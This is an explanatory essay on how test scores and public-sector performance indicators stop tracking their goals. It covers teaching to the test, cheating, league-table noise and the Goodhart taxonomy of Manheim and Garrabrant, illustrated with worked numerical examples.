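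Score inflation is a rise in test scores that is larger than the rise in the learning the test is meant to indicate. Suppose a subject consists of 100 equally important skills, and the test always has one question on each of the same 40. A pupil knows 20 of the 40 tested skills and 30 of the other 60, so she scores 50 per cent and knows 50 skills in all. Her teacher then looks at old papers, spends more time on the 40 tested skills and neglects the other 60. A year later the pupil knows 32 of the tested skills and 18 of the rest. Her score has risen to 80 per cent, but she still knows only 50 skills.

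Nobody has cheated in this example, and the pupil has learned 12 new skills. The mistake is to conclude from her score that she knows 80 per cent of the subject.

### Seven ways to raise a score

*Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classified test preparation by its likely effect on the validity of gains, meaning whether a higher score still supports the conclusion people draw from it. It distinguished seven responses by teachers: more teaching time, harder work, more effective teaching, reallocation (moving time towards what the test covers), alignment (matching lessons to the official curriculum standards), coaching and cheating. The table illustrates them with invented figures for the pupil with 100 skills to learn.

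| Response | Tested skills known (of 40) | Other skills known (of 60) | Score | Share of subject known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| More time, harder work or more effective teaching | 24 | 36 | 60% | 60% |
| Reallocation | 32 | 18 | 80% | 50% |
| Alignment | 28 | 22 | 70% | 50% |
| Coaching on six questions | 20 | 30 | 65% | 50% |
| Teacher corrects ten answers | 20 | 30 | 75% | 50% |

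More time, harder work and more effective teaching produce real gains. The table assumes that the extra teaching covers the whole subject. If the teacher spent all of it on the tested skills, the pupil might know 32 of those and still know 30 of the others. She would have learned 12 more skills, but her score would have risen by 30 points. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a review of the American research, Ho and Polikoff (2025) also cite evidence that schools took time from untested subjects to teach tested ones. A gain in maths can then be real while pupils learn less science.

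Reallocation, alignment and coaching may produce real gains. For reallocation, this depends on whether the neglected skills matter to the people who use the score. If the 60 untested skills were obsolete, the teacher would be right to drop them, and 80 per cent would fairly describe what the pupil knows.

Alignment is harder to judge. In the table, the official standards list 70 of the 100 skills, including all 40 that the test covers. After alignment the pupil knows 49 of the 70, so her score of 70 per cent exactly matches how well she has met the standards but overstates her knowledge of the whole subject by 20 points. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that there are good reasons to align tests with standards but that alignment does not protect against inflation. Koretz explained in *Education Week* (2008) that scores on a test made up entirely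 of worthwhile material will still become inflated if teachers drop other worthwhile material to make room for it.

Koretz uses "coaching" to mean test preparation that concentrates on incidental features of a test. The Massachusetts maths test often included a question on Pythagoras's theorem, which gives the length of the longest side of a right-angled triangle. Few pupils can work out awkward square roots, so the question writers used triangles with whole-number sides, usually 3, 4 and 5 or 5, 12 and 13. A commercial preparation book listed these two sets for pupils to memorise. A pupil who had memorised them could get the question right without knowing the theorem. Other coaching makes a score more accurate, for example when a teacher shows pupils how to fill in an unfamiliar answer sheet.

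Cheating cannot produce a real gain.

Some of the seven types overlap. Alignment is usually a kind of reallocation, because time spent on the standards is taken from something else. An inspector watching a lesson on right-angled triangles would need to know what was on earlier tests to tell whether it was effective teaching, reallocation or coaching. Writers also use the word "coaching" differently. Education Next's *Cheating to the Test* counts subtly coaching pupils as a form of cheating by educators.

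### Older scales of acceptable preparation

Earlier writers had mostly asked which kinds of preparation a teacher ought to use. William Mehrens and John Kaminski (1989) ordered seven practices from general teaching that takes no account of the test to practice on the test itself. They thought that the first was always ethical and that practice on the test itself, or on a published parallel version, never was. The line between ethical and unethical preparation fell somewhere among the practices in between, such as teaching objectives that match those of the test.

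Thomas Haladyna, Susan Nolen and Nancy Haas (1991) were stricter. They considered it unethical to base a curriculum on the content of a test, and highly unethical to send weak pupils home on test day.

James Popham (1991) asked whether each practice broke the ethical norms of the teaching profession, and whether it raised scores without raising pupils' mastery of the wider subject. His second question is nearly the same as Koretz's, so the older scales were not only about ethics.

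A scale of ethics helps teachers decide what to do, while Koretz's classification helps people interpret the scores. The two can lead to quite different conclusions about the same practice. In the example, the teacher who concentrates on the tested standards because her head teacher told her to has done nothing dishonest, yet she inflates the score more than the teacher who corrects ten answers. Sending weak pupils home raises the school's average without inflating any pupil's score. This practice appears on the scale by Haladyna, Nolen and Haas but not among Koretz's seven responses, which all concern pupils who take the test.

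### How much scores have risen without learning

Researchers measure score inflation by comparing gains on the test that matters to schools with gains on an audit test, which covers much the same subject but carries little or no reward or penalty. If pupils have learned more of the subject, scores on both tests should rise by similar amounts.

Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 1991. When an American school district switched from one commercial test to another, its average score in third-grade maths fell by about half a school year. Over the next four years, scores on the new test climbed back to the old level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who did about as badly on it as earlier pupils had on the new test in its first year. Pupils had apparently become good at whichever test the district was using.

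For whole states, the usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by samples of pupils. Kentucky introduced a high-stakes testing programme, KIRIS, in the early 1990s. In two years, average fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but did not rise on NAEP. Maths scores rose on both tests, but the gains on KIRIS were roughly four times as large. KIRIS was built around curriculum standards, so these results support Koretz's view of alignment.

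In Texas, Stephen Klein and colleagues (2000) found that gains on the state's test were several times as large as on NAEP. The gap between white and minority pupils also appeared to close quickly on the state's test, but not on NAEP. Across several studies, including those from Kentucky and Texas, gains on the high-stakes test have commonly been three to six times as large as on the audit test.

New York State introduced a new testing programme in 2006, and its average eighth-grade maths score rose by 0.57 of a standard deviation within three years. The rise on NAEP was 0.08. If scores are normally distributed, the state test gain would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the original distribution to about the 72nd, while the NAEP gain would move her to about the 53rd. Black pupils gained 0.22 of a standard deviation more than white pupils on the state test, which cut the gap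 between them by about a quarter, but the gap on NAEP hardly changed. Comparisons between groups of pupils can therefore also be wrong if some schools prepare for the test more narrowly than others.

These ratios are less exact than they look, because they depend on how much the audit test overlaps with the state's. Suppose an audit test also has 40 questions and shares 30 skills with the test in the example. After reallocation, the pupil can expect to answer 80 per cent of the shared questions correctly and 30 per cent of the other ten, for a score of 67.5 per cent. The audit would show a gain of 17.5 points, although she knows no more than before. If the two tests shared no skills, she would score 30 per cent, and the audit would show a fall. Only an audit test that samples all 100 skills fairly would give the correct score of 50 per cent. Part of the gap between a state's test and NAEP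 may also come from real progress on topics that the state values but NAEP leaves out.

Richard Phelps, a defender of standardised testing, argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that lax test security, rather than high stakes, causes score inflation. He lists what we should see if high stakes were to blame, such as worse inflation in school years close to a graduation test. Poor security does make cheating easier and lets teachers see the questions in advance. But teachers can also learn a good deal about a well-guarded test from earlier years' papers.

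### Predictable questions

Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, examined how much teachers could learn in this way. They used results on individual questions from three states' maths and reading tests under the No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB), the 2001 federal law that required states to test pupils and penalise schools with poor results. The tests regularly emphasised some state standards and never covered others, and a few standards usually accounted for a large share of the marks. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up more of the test in earlier years.

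Reallocation would produce this result, and the evidence comes from the test itself, so it does not depend on finding a suitable audit test. It is still a correlation, however. Test writers may return to certain standards because they are central to the subject, and good teachers would then spend more time on them anyway. This objection applies less to the finding that some standards never appeared, since a state presumably includes a standard because it wants pupils to learn it.

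### Pupils near the pass mark

NCLB judged schools mainly by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score, so schools had most to gain from raising the scores of pupils just below that mark, whom teachers called "bubble kids".

A school could satisfy the law by improving the results of very few pupils. Ho and Polikoff describe a school with 100 pupils, 50 of whom are proficient, and a target of 75 per cent. Under a provision called Safe Harbor, the school also met its target if the number of pupils below proficient fell by a tenth, so it needed only five more pupils to reach proficiency. In California, which also allowed for statistical error, it would have needed only two.

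Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach (2010) studied pupils in Chicago before and after the introduction of NCLB, and of a similar local scheme in the 1990s. Under both, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, but the bottom fifth gained little or nothing. One would expect this if teachers shifted their attention to pupils near the passing mark, though a general improvement in teaching might also have helped the middle most.

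Other researchers have found less harm. Ballou and Springer (2009) compared years in which a grade's results counted under NCLB with years in which they did not. They found the expected trade-off between groups of pupils, but its effect on individual pupils was not large. Evidence that it harmed pupils far below the pass mark was mixed at best, and in the higher grades those pupils seemed to benefit. Ho and Polikoff also cite work that did not find gains concentrated near the pass mark.

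Concentrating effort on pupils near the proficiency mark also falls outside the seven responses, which describe how teachers divide their time between parts of a subject, not between pupils. Each pupil's score may be accurate and her learning real, but the rise in the share of proficient pupils overstates how widely pupils improved.

### Cheating in Chicago

Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers. They searched for classes whose scores jumped in one year and dropped in the next, and whose answers also formed an unlikely pattern, such as a block of identical correct answers to hard questions from pupils who had got easier ones wrong. On this evidence, about 5 per cent of teachers had probably cheated. When the city later retested some classes, those under suspicion lost much of their gain, while classes with large gains but normal answer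 patterns kept theirs.

The method detects crude cheating well but would miss a teacher who whispered a few hints, so 5 per cent is probably too low. But cheating on this scale could not explain a rise like New York's. If one class in 20 had gained one standard deviation by cheating, the state's average would have risen by only 0.05 standard deviations. Cheating would have to be much more common, or much more effective, to account for the difference of 0.49 between the state's test and NAEP.

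An Atlanta court convicted 11 educators of racketeering after a cheating scandal, and commentators there and elsewhere blamed accountability pressure. To counter such manipulation, IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* recommends that every testing system include controlled retests, independent markers or outside monitors sent to schools at random. These measures would not address reallocation, because a pupil who had learned the 40 tested skills would do just as well in front of a monitor.

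### Did pupils learn more?

Scores can be inflated while pupils are learning more. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) used NAEP to test for real learning, comparing states where NCLB introduced penalties for schools with states that already had them. They estimated that the law raised achievement in elementary maths by around a quarter of a standard deviation. Wong and colleagues (2015) found a similar effect in elementary maths and a significant one in middle-school maths, but weaker evidence of an effect in elementary reading.

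Neither study relied on the states' own tests, so the gains are hard to dismiss as score inflation, but the estimates may still be too high. Between 1990 and 2007, average scores in fourth-grade maths rose by more than 0.84 of a standard deviation on the main version of NAEP, but by only about half as much on a second version that the government keeps unchanged for long periods. American scores in an international survey followed the second version more closely. Nobody has explained the difference convincingly. The estimates of NCLB's effect come from the main version, and Koretz has pointed out that they would be considerably smaller on either of the other two tests.

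Results outside the classroom avoid this problem. David Deming and colleagues (2016) followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. Schools at risk of a "Low Performing" label raised their scores on the state's test, and their pupils were later more likely to enter and finish college and earned more at 25. Preparation that taught only test-taking tricks is unlikely to have had these later effects. In higher-performing schools the effect was negative, which the researchers attributed to schools moving weak pupils into categories exempt from the test, such as special education. The Texas tests therefore produced inflated scores and also prompted real improvement in some schools.

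Reviewers disagree about this literature. The National Research Council reported in 2011 that the overall effects of incentive programmes on low-stakes test scores tended to be small, and that several programmes had effectively none. Ho and Polikoff are more positive, partly because they had more recent studies and partly because they do not consider an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small. They acknowledge that results vary between states. Studies that compare schools just above and just below a threshold for penalties found benefits in North Carolina, Wisconsin and Kentucky, but essentially none in Louisiana or Michigan. In New York State the effects ranged from zero to negative. When such a study uses the state's own test, score inflation may account for part of any benefit it finds.

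The evidence suggests that accountability probably raised real learning in maths, particularly among younger children, but by much less than many states' own scores implied.

### Audit tests and less predictable questions

NAEP can show that a state's scores have become inflated but not which schools are responsible, because it tests only samples of pupils. States have to take part only in its reading and maths tests, which are held every two years. In 2010, Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed building an audit into the state's own test. Each test would include some questions that avoid the predictable features of the others. If a school's pupils did well on the familiar questions and badly on the new ones, the school would probably have been preparing them for the test too narrowly.

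Another remedy is to make the whole test harder to predict. If examiners replaced ten of the 40 skills in the example with skills from the other 60, the pupil's score after reallocation would fall from 80 per cent to 67.5. If they chose 40 skills at random every year, an hour's teaching on any skill would add the same expected marks, and the teacher would have no reason to neglect any of them. However, some predictability is necessary, because examiners need successive tests to resemble one another to compare results between years. Much of the remaining predictability comes from habit and from the cost of writing and trying out new questions, and a state willing to pay could reduce it.

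Koretz also recommended setting targets that schools can reach, using several measures, and giving professional judgement a role again. Attainable targets reduce the pressure that leads teachers to take shortcuts. The other two proposals bring back the difficulties Ridgway raised about weighing several measures, and leave room for favouritism.

The pressure on schools has fallen. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 limited penalties mainly to the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of schools and to high schools with low graduation rates, and nearly all states now give credit for pupils' progress as well as for passing. New York's ratio of seven to one is therefore a poor guide to how inflated state scores are today. The pandemic made recent comparisons harder, because the federal government let states shorten their tests, give them remotely and waive the rule that 95 per cent of pupils must take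 part. A change in a state's average since 2019 may reflect a different test or different pupils. The latest published state NAEP results are from 2024, so nobody can yet use them to check gains states have reported since.

The National Center for Education Statistics, a federal agency, regularly makes a different comparison, taking the share of pupils that a state counts as proficient and finding the NAEP score that the same share of the state's pupils exceeded. Ho and Polikoff report that these equivalent scores rose and became more alike across states in the years after the 2015 law. The rise does not rule out widespread new inflation. Inflation would have pushed the equivalent scores down, but tougher state pass marks would have pushed them up, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Suppose 40 per cent of a state's pupils are proficient, and 40 per cent score above 240 on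 NAEP. If the proficient share then rises to 50 per cent while NAEP results stay the same, the equivalent score might fall to 232. The fall would look the same whether teachers had prepared pupils more narrowly or officials had lowered the pass mark.

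## Failures caused by those who measure

Most of the failures described so far began with a response by the people being measured, but the measurer can also spoil a measure without any such response, by choosing it badly, misreading it or changing it. For example, when a state lowers its pass mark, more pupils pass even though no pupil or teacher has done anything differently. Pidd (2005), in *Perversity in public service performance measurement*, observes that measurement can do harm "even when people operate with the best of intentions", and mainly blames governments' preoccupation with control. Kerr's four causes explain why someone might reward the wrong thing, but they do not cover mistakes in counting or in reading the results.

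### Thirteen diseases of measurement

In 1991 Geert Bouckaert and Walter Balk described thirteen "diseases" of measuring productivity in government. Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, report that the diseases come from wrong assumptions, measurement errors, and problems with the content, position and number of measures.

Pangloss disease is the mistaken assumption that there is no need to measure government because, if it were inefficient, somebody would already have changed it. It is named after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best.

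*Public sector productivity* (Dunleavy, 2017) notes that for decades national statisticians measured what governments produced by what they spent, which assumes that productivity never changes. Suppose a job centre places 500 people a year with ten advisers, then finds a way to place 500 with eight. Each adviser now places 25 per cent more people, but the statistics would show output and staff both falling by a fifth and productivity unchanged. *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement* (Kuosmanen and Zhou, 2025) shows that under one common convention, which values output by its cost, an improvement such as better technology can even lower measured productivity.

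Such choices can decide a political argument. Pidd (2012), in *There's still a role for sensible measurement*, describes a dispute in which an academic calculated that NHS productivity had risen, while the health secretary claimed it had fallen by 15 per cent. Pidd did not see this as a reason to stop measuring, since there is no other way to estimate productivity.

Mandelbrot disease is a measurement error that arises because officials who look harder for something usually find more of it. Similarly, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot pointed out that a coastline gets longer as the ruler gets shorter, because a short ruler follows more of the bays. Bouckaert and Balk's example was that northern Britain seemed to have more fires than other parts of Europe because it recorded them better. Van Dooren, Bouckaert and Halligan (2015), in *Performance Management in the Public Sector*, add that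 a country that does more post-mortems may record more murders. A minister who compared the totals would criticise the country with the better records. *International comparisons of public sector performance* argues that comparing countries always involves some "leaps of faith" of this kind.

A measure can also understate what it measures. Researchers often judge a scientific work by how many later papers cite it, but scientists rarely cite Einstein when they use relativity, because his theory has become common knowledge. Van Dooren and colleagues use this as an example of underrepresentation, which can occur without anyone manipulating the measure.

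Pollution affects the content of a measure and occurs when people use the same term for different things. Surveys of public trust, for instance, record how people feel about their government. According to Van Dooren and colleagues, writers have treated the results as a measure of the government's openness, performance or integrity. Two officials who agree that trust must rise may therefore want different things.

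Inflation means having too many indicators. In 2000 the European Union set ten-year economic and social goals and chose 35 indicators to track its members' progress. The set soon grew to 42, and hundreds more accumulated alongside it. A review led by Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, concluded that with more than a hundred indicators almost every country would be best at something, and proposed keeping 14. A simple calculation supports the review's reasoning. If 25 countries were equally good and chance decided who led on each indicator, a country would have a 98 per cent chance of leading on at least one of 100 indicators, but only a 44 per cent chance with 14.

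The remaining source, position, presumably means where in the organisation, or how far ahead, the measurer looks. That would fit myopia and suboptimisation, which are on both Bouckaert and Balk's list and Smith's. Bouckaert and Balk also list paralysis, which Smith calls ossification. These three diseases do harm only when people change how they work in response to the measure, so not all thirteen diseases are errors that a measurer makes alone.

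Van Dooren and colleagues separate the two kinds of harm more clearly. In one, the figures are misleading but the work stays the same, and in the other the work itself changes. They call both "manipulation", though they accept that some of the effects are unplanned. The word suits an agency that overwhelms a minister with indicators to hide a poor result, but not a statistician who records more fires because the fire service has improved its forms.

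### The performance paradox

A measure that worked well at first can become useless later. Van Thiel and Leeuw call this the performance paradox, meaning a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself. Following earlier work by Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta, they give four processes that cause it:

- **Positive learning.** Everyone gets better at the work, and the indicator no longer picks out the bad performers.
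- **Perverse learning.** People discover what the measurer counts and use this to manipulate their results.
- **Selection.** Better performers replace poor ones, so those who remain differ less.
- **Suppression.** People ignore differences in performance.

Positive learning and selection involve no misconduct, and a ministry should usually welcome them. Suppose each job centre in a country handles 100 clients a year. Luck alone then gives a centre's placement rate a standard deviation of about five percentage points. At first the centres' underlying rates average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of ten points. Because variances add, real differences account for 10² ÷ (10² + 5²), or 80 per cent, of the variance in the published rates. Then the weak centres learn from the strong ones, the average rises to 60 per cent, and the standard deviation of the underlying rates falls to five points.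 Real differences now account for only about half the variance.

After positive learning, each centre's figure is as accurate as before, so Van Thiel and Leeuw go too far when they say that the indicators in a performance paradox do not report performance accurately. The ministry can still see how well the centres are doing, but it can no longer rank them with much confidence. It makes a mistake only if it keeps paying bonuses by rank.

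A change in the world can also make an indicator fail. The Dutch police were solving a smaller share of crimes, even though they were arresting more offenders and the courts were punishing more. Part of the reason was that the police were catching more people who had offended in groups. Suppose there are 100 crimes a year, and the police first arrest 30 people who each committed one crime alone. Later they arrest 36 people, of whom 18 acted alone and 18 in groups of three. Arrests have risen by a fifth, but the share of crimes solved has fallen from 30% to 24%. Crime had also become more violent, and the indicator gave a serious crime no more weight than a minor one. Wiebrens and Essers, who studied the case, concluded that the problem was the indicator rather than the performance of the police.

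Van Thiel and Leeuw contrast this with a deliberate case from the NHS, which had promised that nobody would wait more than two years for an operation. Officials counted the wait from the first hospital consultation, so hospitals postponed the consultation. The reported wait fell, but patients waited as long as before. The hospitals exploited a weakness that the measurer had created, and van Thiel and Leeuw argue more generally that a deliberate paradox needs the same conditions as an unintended one.

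Those conditions include vague goals, too few indicators, and indicators chosen because they were easy to produce. A study of the Dutch armed forces' logistics command found that most of its indicators covered internal management, not its main work. The command prepared its reports carefully, but people made little use of them. In *Performance Measurement in the Flemish Public Sector*, Van Dooren (2006) calls such measurement non-functional because it wastes effort without making the work worse.

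Van Dooren and colleagues prefer the name "performance target paradox" because they think setting targets causes the problem. They expect organisations to cluster around a target until the indicator no longer distinguishes between them. That explains some cases, but even without a target, weak job centres could learn from strong ones and Dutch offenders could start working in groups.

### Reading chance as merit

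A league table ranks organisations even when the differences between them are due to luck. The table below shows four job centres with 100 clients each. The 95 per cent intervals show the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| Rank | Clients placed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 56 to 74 |
| 2 | 61 | 51 to 71 |
| 3 | 57 | 47 to 67 |
| 4 | 53 | 43 to 63 |

All four intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the centres is statistically significant. The top and bottom centres are 12 points apart, and they would have to be about 13.5 points apart to pass the usual test. A newspaper that called one the best in the region and the other the worst would have little evidence for it.

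The statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter made this argument about schools and health services in *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996). They thought rankings could not reliably distinguish most institutions from one another, and wanted any published ranking to show how uncertain it was.

The problem is worse when the event is rare. Bevan and Hood point out that only about 2 per cent of heart surgery patients die, so one extra death can greatly change a surgeon's result for the year. If 100 equally good surgeons each operated on 100 patients with that risk, about 13 would have no deaths and about five would have five or more. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove these differences, because the patients in this example are all equally ill.

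Chance also causes regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average. In the job centres where luck accounts for half the variation, the average placement rate is 60 per cent. A centre that scored 70 was probably both good and lucky, and its luck is unlikely to repeat, so its expected score next year is 65. A centre that scored 50 can expect 55. If the ministry praises the first centre and threatens the second, it will see the first decline and the second improve, and may wrongly conclude that threats work better than praise, an error Smith would have called misinterpretation.

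A ranking that is wrong when published can later become accurate. Van Thiel and Leeuw pass on a colleague's suggestion that a university ranked too high because of measurement error will attract better students and may in time improve. Its later results would then appear to confirm the mistaken ranking.

The usual remedy is to collect more data. Four years of results would halve the width of the job centres' intervals, but the staff and managers might have changed by then. A ministry that needs an answer sooner can treat a poor result as a reason to visit the centre and ask questions, rather than as proof that it is performing badly.

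### When the measurer wants good news

The measurer in all these examples wants to know the truth, but governments also gain from good results. Bouckaert notes in *The Public Sector in the XXI. Century* that performance can mean a "presentation" as well as results, and that a good performance story helps make management look legitimate. A minister who has announced shorter waiting times has little to gain from an inquiry into whether the figures are right.

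The main regulator, two national audit bodies and, by one researcher's count, nearly 20 other bodies oversaw English health care under the star ratings, but none of them systematically audited the data behind the ratings. Central units checked that the figures were complete and consistent, but plausible invented figures would pass both checks. Five of the nine cases of improperly altered waiting lists came to light only under pressure from outsiders.

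Bevan and Hood call this gap the "audit hole". They suggest that a suspicious observer might see it as a game of "Nelson's eye", in which the government avoids looking for evidence that might spoil its reported successes. The name refers to the admiral, who is said to have put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order to withdraw.

The English gap may have owed as much to habit as to design. Van Dooren's study of Flanders lists three levels of checking that financial figures normally pass through: an organisation's own controls, its internal auditors and an external auditor. But auditors seldom check other kinds of performance data. Bevan and Hood do not show that anyone decided to leave the gap open.

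A measurer who dislikes a result can also present it differently. If crime has risen across a city, officials can point to the one district where it fell. If one service has done badly, they can average its result with those of services that did well. Van Dooren thinks an average of unlike things makes sense only if it stands for an idea people understand and there is a reasonable way to put its parts on one scale. Prices pass this test because they are all in money. Decibels of traffic noise and kilometres from the nearest shop are harder to combine.

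Replacing an indicator is harder to judge. The Dutch researchers had good reasons for wanting a new measure of police work. But a ministry whose figures are getting worse will always be tempted to blame the indicator, and it is less likely to commission a study of the indicator when the figures are improving. Publishing the old and new measures side by side for a few years would let outsiders see how much of any improvement came from the change of indicator.

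Lowering a pass mark can raise the pass rate considerably without any extra teaching. If scores are normally distributed and 40 per cent of pupils pass, lowering the mark by a quarter of a standard deviation raises the share to 50 per cent. That change in the mark is about as large as the real gain in elementary maths scores that researchers credited to the No Child Left Behind Act.

In 2024 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction adopted new pass marks for its main school test and renamed the levels, so that "proficient" became "meeting" expectations. The share of pupils at or above that level rose substantially. The department explained that its old marks had been tied to NAEP, the federal test, and that the new ones, set with the help of Wisconsin teachers, matched the state's own curriculum standards. It also warned against comparing the results with earlier years. Republican legislators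 accused it of lowering standards and passed a bill to restore the link with NAEP. Governor Tony Evers vetoed the bill in 2025, although he too had criticised how the department made the change.

The official reason for the change is reasonable, because NAEP's "proficient" level is deliberately demanding and does not mean that a pupil is working at grade level. But the change also made the results look better just as schools were trying to recover from the pandemic, and made that recovery harder to track. These facts do not prove the department's motive.

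### One class or two?

Honest error and self-serving measurement can produce identical figures. A ministry might lower a pass mark because the old one was unreasonable, or to look better before an election, and in either case it will report that more pupils passed. A classification meant to describe what happens to the figures should therefore put both in the same category.

Misreading results and choosing the wrong indicators need different remedies. A measurer who misreads a league table needs a statistician, uncertainty intervals around the results and perhaps fewer rankings. One who has chosen the wrong indicators may need advice from the people who do the work. Van Thiel and Leeuw note that an organisation that designs its own indicators can tilt them in its favour, while a ministry that designs them alone will learn only about what it thought to ask. They also recommend using several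 indicators that are not closely correlated and changing them from time to time.

None of this would help with a measurer who prefers not to know. In that case someone else has to audit the data, as Bevan and Hood recommended for the NHS. It would also help if the measurer could not change the definitions or choose the publication date alone. However, an independent auditor does little to prevent honest errors. She could confirm that a job centre placed 65 of its 100 clients, and the ministry could still mistake the centre's luck for skill.

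The direction of the errors is some evidence of whether they are honest or deliberate. Honest mistakes should sometimes make the measurer's own services look worse than they are, as they did with the Dutch police. A long run of changes that all improve the figures is more suspicious, but it does not prove bad faith. Officials who check every disappointing result and accept every pleasing one will also produce flattering figures, without intending to deceive anyone. Such cases fall between the two classes and may well be more common than deliberate deception. Applying the same checks to good results as to bad ones would help, whatever the officials' motives.

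The Dutch Ministry of Finance advised other ministries to penalise the bodies they fund for missing information instead of poor results, and to let those bodies explain why they had failed. This makes bad news safer to report. It would not restrain a ministry that wanted good news for itself, unless a parliament or an outside auditor applied the same rule to it.

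## Classifying by behaviour or by statistical and causal mechanism

Most of the lists so far sort failures by what somebody does, such as a head teacher holding back, a clerk altering a record or an official misreading a league table. In 2017 Garrabrant proposed sorting failures by why the link between measure and goal breaks. MIRI announced the 2018 paper as a more detailed write-up of his scheme.

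Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between measure and goal to collapse. Optimisation here means any push towards higher values of the measure. A measurer can push by selecting (keeping only the cases that score above some threshold) or by intervening (changing something in the system). For example, a ministry selects when it closes job centres with few placements, and intervenes when it orders every centre to hold more interviews.

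### The four categories and their models

In the regressional category, the measure equals the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise.

The result is regression to the mean, as in the league tables of job centres. The cases with the highest M have probably been lucky, so their G is lower than their M suggests. If the ministry hires advisers by an entrance test, and ability accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in scores, candidates who score 20 points above average are only 16 points better than average, on average. The ministry should still hire the highest scorer. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the simplest effect and also the most fundamental, because only an exact measure avoids it.

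Extremal failure occurs when pushing a measure higher leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In one version, called model insufficiency, the measurer has relied on too simple a relationship. Suppose an adviser who holds n interviews a week places 0.1n − 0.001n² clients. Officials who have only seen advisers hold between 10 and 30 interviews a week find that placements rise from 0.9 to 2.1, almost in a straight line. Extending that line predicts 5.1 placements from 80 interviews, but the true figure is 1.6.

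In the other version, a change of regime, the officials know the correct relationship for the range they have seen, but it changes beyond that range. Garrabrant's example, which Manheim repeats in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. Height generally helps at basketball, but Wadlow grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

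In the causal category, the measurer's intervention changes the relationship. An engineer who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind and invalidate the model. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene. The two teachers in the table are their examples, and the firm is invented.

| Where the measurer intervenes | Structure beforehand | Example |
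|---|---|---|
| A shared cause | X affects both goal and measure | A teacher trains general test-taking skills, and pupils' scores on one test then predict their scores on another less well |
| An intermediary | The goal affects X, and X affects the measure | A firm that wants healthy staff refuses sick leave, so absence falls but illness does not |
| The measure itself | Any | A teacher changes pupils' marks |

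If the measurer only selects, Manheim and Garrabrant class the resulting error as regressional or extremal, even when it comes from a wrong idea about causes. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes someone who removes birds because they eat crops, although the birds were also eating other pests. This failure is causal because removing the birds changes the system. Manheim writes there that causal failure is always a mistake of understanding, whereas he and Garrabrant had earlier held that it needs no misunderstanding. His later view seems easier to accept, since the model would not have misled an engineer who had allowed for the lost wind.

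The adversarial category adds an agent whose goals differ from the measurer's. In adversarial misalignment, the agent exploits a selection that it knows the measurer will make. The simple model is

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A × X,

where R stands for the regulator and A for the agent. Suppose a ministry buys the training courses with the highest estimated benefit (M_R), and X is the error in its estimate. A supplier who knows the errors can offer only courses with a high M_A. If X averages zero, M_A is no guide to profit (G_A) across all possible courses. But the ministry mostly buys courses that it overrates, and among those a high M_A does indicate a high profit. The estimates may have been a decent guide to courses in general, but they are a poor guide to the ones on offer. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives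 a real case from electricity markets that set prices by a known method. Enron legally used the timing of maintenance to move those prices in its favour.

In a cobra effect, the measurer causes the failure by offering an incentive that makes the measure one of the agent's goals, alongside those it already had. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The breeders raised the measure through a cause the officials had ignored, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent raises the measure only by selecting from what already exists. For example, a basketball scout whose pay depends on his recruits' height might sign taller and taller men until some of them could hardly run.

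### One behaviour, two mechanisms

A behavioural list records what an observer could see people do, while a list of mechanisms records why the measure stopped tracking the goal. Suppose the ministry doubles the required number of interviews from forty to eighty a week, advisers halve the length of each one, and placements do not rise. An observer would correctly report hurried interviews, but that would not explain why placements did not rise.

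The explanation could be extremal, in which case extra interviews did help people find work up to forty a week, but interviews half as long are too short to be useful. The ministry should then return to forty. The explanation could instead be causal. Towns with many vacancies attract more jobseekers to the centre and also place more of them, so interviews and placements rose together although neither caused the other. Requiring more interviews creates no vacancies, so if this explanation is right, no number of interviews will raise placements.

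One mechanism can also produce several behaviours. For example, one adviser may invent interviews, another may record a long interview as two, and a manager may leave a bad week out of the total. Smith's distinction between fraud and creative reporting would separate some of these cases, but in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms all three people change the measure directly without affecting the goal.

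### The altered marks

Manheim and Garrabrant define three of the four Goodhart categories by mechanism and the fourth by who is involved. Regressional, extremal and causal failures can occur when only the measurer is involved. Adversarial failures require other agents, but Manheim and Garrabrant write that these agents cause failures "following any of the earlier paradigms", so the adversarial category has no mechanism of its own.

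According to a footnote to their example of a teacher who changes pupils' marks, the case is causal only if the teacher is the measurer, and is a different case if she is the agent. If she sets a quiz to find out which pupils need help, then raises the low marks to spare their feelings, she has spoiled her own measure and the failure is causal. If the head teacher uses the quiz to judge her, and she raises the same marks by the same amount to protect her job, the failure is adversarial, although the marks are just as useless for finding out who needs help.

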